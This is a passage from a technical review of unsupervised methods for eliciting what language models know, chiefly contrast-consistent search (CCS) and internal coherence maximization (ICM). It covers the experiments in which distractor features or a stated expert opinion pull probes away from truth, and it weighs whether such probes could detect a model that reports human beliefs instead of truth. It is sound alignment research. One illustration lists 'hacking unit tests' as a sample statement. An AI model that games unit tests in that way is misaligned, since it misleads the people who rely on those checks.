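θ·(φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x−)) > 0

The bias b cancels out, so CCS classifies each question by the sign of the pair difference along one direction. The two simpler methods do the same, and the three methods differ only in how they choose that direction.

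Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. They take this as support for the view that the consistency condition has little effect.

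This is fairly weak evidence. Some questions are harder than others, so we would expect even quite different methods to make some of the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues' claim that PCA "ignores" consistency also isn't quite right. The variance of the pair differences grows when the two halves of a pair have opposite signs, as the formula for Var(X − Y) in the previous section shows, and having opposite signs is a form of consistency. PCA therefore gets some of the benefit just by working on contrast pairs. So the comparison shows that the CCS loss adds little once we have the pairs, which already have "one is true and the other is false" built into them.

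Fry and colleagues separated the two ingredients more directly. For a direction of fixed length, they measured how far apart the halves of each pair lie (averaging the squared distances to get σ_d²) and how far the pair as a whole lies from zero (averaging the squared sums of the two halves to get σ_m²). They then minimised

L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the distance between the halves counts, which is essentially PCA. As λ approaches 1, the method cares more about placing the two halves at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. If b is 0, that is just what consistency requires, because σ(u) and σ(v) add up to 1 only when v = −u.

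The value of λ that best imitated CCS was always at least 0.9. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.17 for PCA and 0.78 between CCS probes from different random starts. So the consistency part of the loss moves the probe to quite a different direction from PCA's. The table shows the effect on accuracy, in percent, averaged over five datasets.

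| Activations | Random probes | CCS | PCA | New objective, λ chosen with labels | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 75.6 | 86.7 |

PCA is two points ahead on average, but individual results differ widely in both directions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, CCS got 52% and PCA got 78% from UnifiedQA's encoder, while CCS got 98% and PCA got 87% from its decoder. The consistency loss can help or hurt by more than ten points, and there is no obvious way to know which without labels. The new objective leads, but the comparison is unfair because Fry and colleagues used the training labels to choose λ.

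The BoolQ probes also show that a probe's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. The encoder probe gave much more confident answers than the decoder probe, whose outputs were clustered around 0.5, yet the encoder probe was the one at chance. Fry and colleagues recommend against reading these outputs as probabilities.

News topics are an even clearer case where a truth probe exists but unsupervised methods don't find it. On the encoder's activations, a linear probe trained on labels got 95% of the AG News questions right. CCS and PCA, which are unsupervised, found other features and got 53% and 52%.

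### Twenty probes, or one feature found twenty times?

There is also some evidence that CCS has more than one solution in practice. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. He used only datasets where a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On UnifiedQA, with all these datasets combined, the first probe's accuracy was 92% and the second's was 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over all twenty. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions, and that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, whereas Burns had hoped it would take only a few.

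A CCS author replied that twenty directions don't necessarily represent twenty different features. Suppose every true text sits at the point (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1). Each coordinate alone then separates the true texts from the false ones, so the three directions give the same answers even though they are at right angles to each other.

The reply is persuasive as far as these datasets go. If two probes are right on 92% and 91% of the questions, they can disagree on at most 17%, because at least one of them has to be wrong wherever they differ. Probes this accurate can't resemble the arbitrary classifiers in the theorems. Roger also found that removing a single direction, from the average false text to the average true one, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The CCS author took this as a sign that there is really only one truth-like feature.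 Other commenters replied that removing this direction tends to defeat linear probes on all sorts of data, so the result may reflect geometry more than language models.

The twenty probes' agreement on easy questions doesn't show what they would output on difficult ones. A probe for the reviewer's opinion would differ from a truth probe only on cases like the flawed program, and benchmarks made of questions with well-known answers contain few such cases.

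### When another feature is stronger than truth

A small example shows how a method can satisfy every rule and still miss a truth feature that is easy to read. Suppose that after normalisation the pair differences vary along only two directions. Along the first, which reflects some competing feature, each difference is either 3 or −3. Along the second, which reflects truth, it is either 1 or −1. The two features are independent, so four kinds of pair are equally common:

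(3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1)

The variance is 3² = 9 along the competing feature and 1² = 1 along truth, so the competing feature accounts for 90% of the total. Because the features are independent, the top principal component points exactly along the competing feature. Sorting the pairs by this component puts (3, 1) and (3, −1) in the same group although their right answers differ, and accuracy is 50%. Sorting by the second coordinate, truth, would have classified every pair correctly.

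CCS has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the two halves of each pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, at 1.5 and −1.5 along the competing feature and at 0.5 and −0.5 along truth. The consistency term is then zero for both directions. Only the confidence term differs between them, and it depends on the length of θ.

| Length of θ | Loss along the competing feature | Loss along truth |
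|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.033 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Truth needs a θ three times as long to reach the same loss as the competing feature. When θ is long enough, both losses are practically zero and the difference hardly matters. But training starts with a short θ, so the competing feature has the advantage from the first step.

The LDA-like method is less affected by scale. In this noiseless example it gives both directions a perfect score, because each direction's values form two exact clumps. But real activations are noisy, and the same amount of noise blurs clumps at 1 and −1 much more than clumps at 3 and −3.

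This failure is easy to notice because the two features are independent, which gives an obviously bad accuracy of 50%. If the competing feature instead matched the right answer on 80% of the questions, sorting by the top principal component would give 80% accuracy, and on a benchmark it would look like a fairly good truth probe.

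## What do the probes find when another feature competes with truth?

In the small example above, the method found a competing feature instead of truth because that feature varied three times as much. Farquhar and colleagues tried to cause the same failure in real language models. They took questions from standard benchmarks, added a feature unrelated to the right answer, and checked which of the two the unsupervised methods found.

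Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind. They repeated the tests on T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which splits the pair differences into two clusters so that each difference is closest to the average of its own cluster. They used an untrained random probe as the floor and a probe trained on golden labels as the ceiling.

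Farquhar and colleagues ran each method from 50 random starting points, called seeds. They report the results for every seed, which shows how often each outcome occurs, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss. The ceiling that Farquhar and colleagues report may be too high, because they scored the supervised probe on its own training questions, which it can partly memorise.

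### A random word at the end of each review

The simplest test used IMDb film reviews. The usual text gives a review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added a final word, "Banana" for a randomly chosen half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. Since the word is random, a probe that sorts reviews by it will be right about the sentiment only 50% of the time.

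Without the extra word, all three unsupervised methods classified sentiment well from Chinchilla's activations. With it, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values gave mixed results. A substantial number separated the two words perfectly, and others didn't.

A plot of the top three principal components shows a prominent split by word and a weaker one by sentiment, so the activations still carried the sentiment even though the methods found something else. But the extra word was unusually well placed, because the researchers read the activations at the end of the text, which is now the word "Banana" or "Shed".

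The results were less uniform across other models and datasets. Besides the film reviews, the researchers used BoolQ and DBpedia, a set of short texts to sort by topic.

| Model and data | PCA and k-means | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, film reviews | The word | The word, for many seeds |
| Chinchilla, BoolQ | Roughly as for film reviews | Roughly as for film reviews |
| Chinchilla, DBpedia | The right topic | The right topic or the word, depending on the seed |
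| T5-11B, film reviews and BoolQ | As for Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | As for Chinchilla, with lower accuracy |
| T5-11B, DBpedia | Neither (about chance) | Neither (about chance) |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | More resistant to the word | Sometimes the word |

Chinchilla's results on DBpedia are the most useful for judging the role of salience. The top principal component separates the pairs by their right answer, and the second separates them by word, so PCA finds the right topic by definition. CCS has no such guarantee. Its probes often found the right topic, but with some seeds they found the word instead. Geometric salience seems to influence which feature CCS finds, but not determine it.

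### How can a probe for "Banana" be consistent?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also described the work in a post on the Alignment Forum, where the researcher Sam Marks commented that the result looked impossible. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same extra word, so a probe that detects only that word must give both halves the same output, which the CCS loss penalizes.

The numbers bear him out. Suppose the probe gives 1 to every text ending in "Banana" and 0 to every text ending in "Shed". The consistency term is then

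"Banana": [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1

"Shed": [0 − (1 − 0)]² = 1

These experiments used the corrected confidence term, which is 0 in both cases. The average loss is therefore 1, four times that of a probe that always outputs 0.5. As a classifier, the word-only probe also couldn't tell the two kinds of review apart, because its final answer would be ½[1 + (1 − 1)] = 0.5 for a "Banana" review and ½[0 + (1 − 0)] = 0.5 for a "Shed" review.

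Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that the CCS probes had found a different feature, which combines the extra word with the answer before it. This feature is the product a × w, where a is 1 if the text gives the answer "positive" and −1 if it gives "negative", and w is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed".

| Text ends with | a | w | a × w | Word-only probe | Combined probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
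| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The combined probe gives the two halves of every pair opposite outputs, so its loss is zero. Its final answer is 1 for every "Banana" review and 0 for every "Shed" review, which matches the experiment. The first theorem in the previous section constructs this same probe for the property "ends in Banana".

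Normalisation doesn't remove this feature. Across the "positive" texts, a is always 1, while w and a × w both average 0, so subtracting the average removes a but not the other two. PCA and k-means then use the difference between the halves of each pair. In that difference, w cancels out and a × w becomes 2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed".

Truth has the same form. If s is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the text is true when the answer matches the review, or a × s = 1. Shah pointed out that this makes the problem hard to fix with more thorough normalisation, because removing every such combination would also remove truth.

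His explanation assumes that the model itself computes a × w and stores it along a direction of its own. A linear probe can't compute a × w from a and w alone, because the four texts would sit at the corners of a square, with the ones that belong together at opposite corners, and no straight line separates the two pairs. Shah suggested that storing a, w and a × w separately could be useful to a model, since it lets later layers read any yes/no function of the two features linearly. He said that plots he had made supported the idea, but they weren't in the paper, and he didn't remember whether they were of this experiment.

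Marks thought the assumption was "absolutely bonkers" and set out to disprove it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, he put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and their negations, and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. He then trained linear probes on labeled data to detect the combination of "Alice" and "not", which has no obvious use to the model. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. When he subtracted the average activations of the negated and plain statements separately, as CCS does, a probe could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the combination. He concluded that Shah had been right.

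This makes Shah's reply credible but doesn't confirm it for Chinchilla. Marks's probes were trained with labels, so they show that the combination is available, but not whether it is prominent enough for an unsupervised method to find. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model got above 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on the combination. The commenter called these results preliminary. In the same discussion, a member of Farquhar's team expected most such combinations to be less salient than the features they combine.

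### An opinion that the prompt states

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction than ending the text with "Banana" or "Shed". The new prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. After each review, they added a sentence stating that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, chosen at random. They then asked for the reader's own view and ended the prompt with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

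On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS results no longer split by seed. The principal components show two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, and the review's sentiment appears only as a division within each group. Changing the layer made little difference. T5-11B and most of the tests on BoolQ and DBpedia showed a similar pattern.

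A single mention of Alice's opinion had too little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the main test on that model repeated the opinion in several sentences. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of repetitions from zero to seven and found that the methods tracked Alice's view after one repetition on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but needed more on T5-FLAN-XXL. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust.

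This is better evidence for salience than a single comparison would be. Repeating an opinion presumably makes it more prominent, and the researchers set the number of repetitions rather than inferring prominence from what the probes found. But the number of repetitions is only a proxy for salience, and it can't be used to compare the salience of Alice's opinion with that of the review's sentiment.

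It is less clear whether the methods found an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probes may only detect whether two words match. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the half of the pair that ends in "positive" uses the same word twice, while the other half uses two different words. If she thinks it is negative, the half that ends in "negative" has the matching words. A probe that gives 1 to matching words and 0 to different ones therefore has zero loss and predicts Alice's opinion perfectly, without representing Alice or her beliefs.

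In the notation used for "Banana", w is Alice's word, and a × w is 1 whenever the two words match, so "the answer agrees with Alice" and "the same word appears twice" are the same function on this data. The extra repetitions don't separate them, because every added sentence uses the word "positive" or "negative" again. A better test would have Alice express her view in other words, such as by recommending the film to a friend.

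Both interpretations count against the idea that CCS finds truth, but they have different implications for the original worry about human judgement. A probe that tracks a trusted expert's opinion would be a small version of the "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude. A probe that detects repeated words is only picking up a pattern in the text, which better prompts might avoid.

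### An opinion that the prompt only implies

Farquhar and colleagues next ran a test without the repeated word, using DBpedia questions that each offer two possible topics. The prompt began with three worked examples of Alice's answers, all correct in the ordinary version. In the altered version, she got an album right but gave the wrong topic for two companies, and the prompt explained that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". After the examples came the question for the probe, which ended with Alice choosing one of the two topics.

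Half of the test questions were about companies and half were about the other thirteen topics. The researchers used only the questions on the other topics to decide which side of each probe meant "right". If they had also used the company questions, they might have flipped all the answers of a probe that followed Alice, which would have hidden the effect.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. The rest were mostly right on both. PCA and k-means were much less affected and stayed accurate on companies. Even so, the activations formed four distinct clusters, divided by the right choice and by whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that PCA and k-means were at the same risk.

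The result depends a lot on what we count as truth. The text to be judged is a statement about what Alice will say, and the prompt has just explained that she won't say "company". If she picks "animal" for a company, the sentence reporting her choice is accurate, although her answer is wrong. A probe that follows Alice could be detecting a true description of her behaviour. The scoring uses the correct topic as the standard of truth, as a user of the method would want, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to judge by it.

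PCA, k-means and more than half of the CCS probes ignored Alice and found the correct topic, even though the prompt pointed to a different answer. The correct topic must therefore have been quite salient in Chinchilla's activations on this dataset. This mildly supports the salience prior, but it doesn't help someone using CCS, who would have to choose among the probes without labels and couldn't rely on the lowest loss to find the right one.

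The results were different again for the two T5 models. On T5-11B, the CCS probes scored only about 60% on the other thirteen topics and much higher on companies, with both versions of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues think these probes mostly detected whether a text was about a company. If so, the probes found a competing feature instead of truth even with the ordinary prompt, where Alice answers correctly. The researchers had, however, made that feature prominent by making half of the test about companies.

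T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate throughout. Its top principal component matched the right choice, with a second grouping by company, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it was partly luck that the order wasn't reversed. But the model also resisted "Banana" and single mentions of Alice's opinion, which they attribute to its training on instructions, so its accuracy may depend less on luck than that result suggests. If that training makes correct answers more prominent in general, the salience prior would be safer for some models than for others.

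### Three reasonable prompts with different accuracies

The last of the four tests added no competing feature. It used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. Each text contains a question, an answer that may be right or wrong, a question about whether that answer is true, and a final "True" or "False". Farquhar and colleagues compared three versions of the prompt.

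The default version contained only that. The "professor" version began by introducing a Professor Smith, who has instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The researchers copied this wording from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, so nobody could accuse them of designing the prompt to get a particular result. The "literal" version kept the instructions but removed the professor, in case the character affected the results.

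With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor on the default prompt and better on the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt also helped, so the improvement didn't require the professor. In the plots, true and false answers formed no visible clusters with the default prompt, but the separation was somewhat clearer with the others. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the T5 models, and T5-11B mostly stayed around chance whatever the prompt.

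Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on "irrelevant aspects of a prompt". That seems too strong, because an instruction to avoid common myths is relevant to a benchmark made of common myths. The instruction may well cause the model to evaluate the answers differently, and Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS can only work if the model evaluates the statement. The clearer clusters suggest that the instructions changed the activations themselves, not just which direction a method picked.

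Their practical point doesn't depend on this. Someone with a list of unlabelled questions has to choose a prompt, and all three versions are sensible. The researchers could tell which was best only because they had the correct labels. Averaging over wordings may not solve the problem either. When they compared a single prompt with the several that Burns and colleagues had used for each dataset, they saw no major effect on the other benchmarks, apart from a slight gain on BoolQ for two of the three models.

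### Plain sentences and their negations

CCS can also fail on simple factual sentences with nothing added to them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested it on the 60-layer LLaMA 30b. Each contrast pair was an ordinary statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Such pairs are closer to the idea behind CCS than a film review followed by a label.

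The probes usually reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, barely above the minimum possible for CCS. The table gives results for probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which makes them more flexible than linear probes. About half the sentences in each group were true, so a good truth probe's output would average near 0.5 in both of the last two columns.

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
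|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes detected whether a sentence contained a negation. At layer 52, they detected some other feature that was no more closely related to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann applied normalisation, which should have prevented the first of these failures, but it equalises only the average and spread of each group. Suppose the plain sentences lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups already have the same average and spread along each axis, so normalisation changes nothing. No linear probe can separate the two groups, but a probe with a hidden layer can, by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign.

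A strictly linear probe would avoid this particular problem, and the original CCS used one, but it didn't help accuracy. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that linear probes were 53% to 56% accurate, with losses of only 0.002 to 0.004. The probes satisfied the rules almost perfectly, but what they found had little to do with truth.

Training on labels didn't fully solve the problem either. Probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on labelled statements with few negations were 81% to 83% accurate on a set of scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. Accuracy that far below 50% means the probes were systematically wrong. They may have detected which words belong together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together just as well in a sentence with "doesn't". Adding the plain facts and some negated statements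 about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

So supervised probes can also learn a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. Golden labels for a few negated sentences were enough to reveal the problem, whereas the CCS loss did not.

Levinstein and Herrmann also give a general argument that consistency can't guarantee truth. For any sentence x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is 1. If P is "commonly believed", "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability just as truth does.

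This is correct, but CCS checks something slightly different. It applies one probe to a statement and to its negation. In a society where most people believe the Earth does not orbit the Sun, a probe for "true and commonly believed" gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" a 0 because it isn't commonly believed. The probe also gives the negation a 0 because the negation is false, so the pair has a loss of 1. The feature is inconsistent on exactly those questions where truth and common belief differ.

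Their other example, "believed by most people", does escape detection, because it gives 0 to the statement and 1 to its negation and so has a loss of zero. The argument therefore works for features that give 1 to one answer and 0 to the other on every question, such as the reviewer's opinions in the previous section.

### How often would truth lose on ordinary data?

These experiments supply several clear cases in which CCS prefers another feature to truth, and even one is enough to refute the claim that its objective picks out truth. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often CCS would fail in normal use, because Farquhar and colleagues chose features that they expected to be prominent, split them evenly across the data and made them independent of the right answer.

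Competing features could be less or more of a problem in natural data. A typical accidental pattern would probably be less prominent than Alice's repeated opinion, but nobody would know to look for it. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues give the example of questions that happen to begin with either "What" or "Why". They add that the researchers' own misconceptions might affect how they word the questions, which would be even harder to notice.

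Farquhar and colleagues also tried to show that CCS can find the beliefs of a group of people. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs, hoping that the probes would reproduce those beliefs, but the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. They list several possible reasons, including a bug in their code, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and a wrong hypothesis. Most of the five authors they polled still gave the hypothesis a probability of about 90–95%, and one gave it 75%.

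That failed test deserves more weight than its place in a blog post suggests, because it came closest to testing the most serious worry, that CCS will recover a coherent human viewpoint, without stating the viewpoint in the prompt. The tests that worked used a random word, a stated opinion that a word-matching probe could reproduce, and a character whose behaviour the prompt explained in detail. The same authors were over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly useful for alignment, but only 70% confident that this holds for consistency-based methods in general. Measuring how often probes find a competing feature instead of truth would require datasets where nobody planted that feature so heavily. Researchers began testing this in 2026.

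## How does internal coherence maximization choose its labels?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) works with a model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen and colleagues give a base model a list of unlabelled claims and search for a set of "True" and "False" labels that fit together. They then train the base model on those labels.

Each claim ends with the words "I think this Claim is", so the label is the next word. A claim might be a worked solution to a school mathematics problem, or a statement that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

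### The score

Base models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. ICM uses it to measure how well a set of labels fits together. Suppose we have labelled three claims, A, B and C. We show the model B and C with their labels, then A without one, and record the probability of the label we chose for A. We do the same for B and C and add up the logarithms. The total is the set's mutual predictability:

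P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims in D with their labels)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. Every term is zero or negative. A label with a probability of 0.9 adds −0.11, one with 0.5 adds −0.69 and one with 0.01 adds −4.6, so a single label that clashes with the rest can lower the total more than dozens of slightly uncertain ones.

If the labels all follow one concept that the model can recognise, each should be easy to predict from the others. But labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. ICM therefore subtracts a count of broken logical rules:

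I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

where c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. People supply the rules, and Wen and colleagues use only simple ones. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The full score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

Internal coherence maximization starts with α = 50, which makes the penalty for a contradiction small. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as reducing the probability of a single label from 1 to 0.96. This helps explain why maximizing the score alone still left many contradictions, and why the search needs a separate step to repair them.

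### The search

There are 2²⁵⁶⁰ ways to label 2,560 claims, so nobody can try them all. ICM uses a search inspired by simulated annealing, a standard technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on so that it doesn't get stuck. It works as follows:

1. Give random labels to about eight claims and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick a claim, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled claims with a logical link to labelled ones get about 100 times the usual weight.
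3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of all the other labelled claims.
4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of the two labels and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it rose, keep the change. If it changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), and otherwise undo it.
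6. Return to step 2.

Internal coherence maximization starts with random labels on some of the claims, as a compromise between labeling none and labeling all of them. When Wen and colleagues started with no labels, the model had too little context about the task and did little better than guessing. When they started with a random label on every claim, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

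The repair comes before the comparison so that one correct label can overturn earlier mistakes. The first version of the paper illustrates this with sums. Suppose the set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labelled "True", and the search adds "5 + 5 = 10" as "True". The two answers to 5 + 5 contradict each other, so the search compares the set where 8 is the right answer with the set where 10 is. The second should score higher. If the search scored the new label before the repair, it might reject that label.

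The temperature T controls how often the search accepts a worse score. At step n it is

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99·log n))

This gives a temperature of 10 at the first step, about 1.8 at step 100 and about 1.3 at step 1,000. Adding a label often lowers the score, because it adds a negative term to P(D). Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. With α = 50, the score falls by 5.3, so the search would keep the label 59% of the time at the first step but only 5% of the time at step 100. With α = 20, it would keep the label 31% of the time at step 100. Wen and colleagues reduce α to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels, which they judge by the search's speed, without consulting correct answers.

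In tests on 128 claims, the search took two to four steps per claim on average. The finished labels were then used either as examples in a long prompt or to fine-tune the base model, and the model's accuracy was measured on new claims.

### Four statements about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- x₂: honesty is more harmless than lying
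- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- x₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. The rules require x₁ and x₂ to have different labels, and likewise x₃ and x₄, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. The intended one is False, True, False, True. It should score well because, given the model's concept of harmlessness, x₂ and x₄ are easy to predict from each other and are more likely to be both true than both false.

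Reversing every label gives True, False, True, False, which doesn't break a rule either. It is just as systematic, since we would get it if "harmless" meant "harmful" or "True" meant "False". Logic can't distinguish the two labellings, so the difference has to come from the model's prior understanding of those words.

To illustrate how large that difference might be, suppose that before seeing any labels, the model gives 95% probability to the words having their usual meaning and 5% to the labels being reversed. Suppose also that it expects 90% of labels to follow the pattern in either case. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label given the other three.

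| Labels for x₁ to x₄ | Broken rules | Probability of each label | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True (intended) | 0 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False (reversed) | 0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | −0.51 |
| False, True, True, False (mixed) | 0 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.10, 0.10 | −5.40 |
| True, False, False, True (mixed) | 0 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.64, 0.64 | −5.40 |

Mixed labellings, which CCS's rules would allow, score clearly lower on mutual predictability than the intended labelling. But its reverse scores almost the same. Given three reversed labels, this imaginary model predicts a fourth, although it initially gave the usual meaning a 95% probability. With eight statements of the same kind, the scores of the intended and reversed labellings would differ by less than 0.0001.

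*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares ICM's score with a closely related one that predicts each label from only the labels before it. In the illustration, the first label, predicted without examples, would have a probability of 0.86 in the intended labelling and 0.14 in the reversed one. The two labellings' total scores would differ by about 2.9 however many statements we added. The sequential score therefore retains the model's initial understanding, whereas mutual predictability can lose it because every label gets support from all the others. The paper notes that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity when beliefs justify one another.

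Real base models seem harder to mislead than this imaginary one. Wen and colleagues started the search with entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell only moderately, whereas the imaginary model would probably have continued the reversed pattern. The search may also help because it starts with few labels, when the prior meaning of the words has the most influence on each prediction.

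ICM's labels are words that already mean something to the model, so the researchers don't need golden labels to decide which group is which. This is a practical advantage over CCS, whose loss doesn't identify which of its two groups is "true". But the example doesn't show which concept the model is using, because "more harmless", "more socially approved" and "what a cautious reviewer would prefer" all give the same four labels.

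### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (solutions to school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA, the blog posts sorted by the author's gender, and Alpaca (pairs of replies ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness). They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter one for the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on test questions.

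| Labels used | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Author gender | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 79.7 | 68.0 |
| Golden labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | 80.5 | – |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | – | 65.5 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 77.0 | 65.2 |
| None (CCS probe) | 67.0 | 63.0 | – | 53.0 |

ICM came within about one point of golden labels on the three tasks where that comparison is available. Without examples, the base models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so the labels brought out a lot of ability that a plain question did not. Wen and colleagues were sceptical of such good results, so they repeated the runs with a copy of the data without golden labels, and one of them reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

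The TruthfulQA figure needs a qualification because the consistency rule for this dataset uses the golden labels, as Shrivastava and colleagues explain. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. A question with six answers therefore has two permitted labellings instead of 64. If the model can identify just one answer as clearly wrong, the rule may determine the labels of all the others.

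For one question, about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires all four to have the same label, and they can't all be true, so it reveals that they are all false. But this leak probably doesn't explain most of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the logical rules from TruthfulQA reduced accuracy only moderately.

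In the Alpaca experiment, the human training labels came from one person per example, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM's labels were therefore better than one person's at predicting what several people would agree on. This is useful, but it shows a closer match to shared human opinion and is not evidence of a standard independent of that opinion.

ICM's large lead over CCS is also hard to attribute to the score alone. Wen and colleagues favored CCS in one way, by reporting its best layer and the better of the two ways to assign its labels. But CCS trains a small probe on fixed activations, whereas ICM's labels can be used to retrain the model. A probe that Shrivastava and colleagues based on the idea of mutual predictability did about as well as CCS on several datasets.

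To study the mistakes in ICM's labels, Wen and colleagues flipped some golden labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels still worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors follow a pattern that fits that understanding, which makes them less disruptive than random errors but would also make them harder to notice without an answer key.

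### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues, many of whom work at Anthropic, also used ICM to train an assistant from the base model of the company's Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers usually collect human preferences between pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict them, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant towards replies the reward model scores highly. Here, ICM instead supplied the preferences for 5,000 pairs, based on the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".

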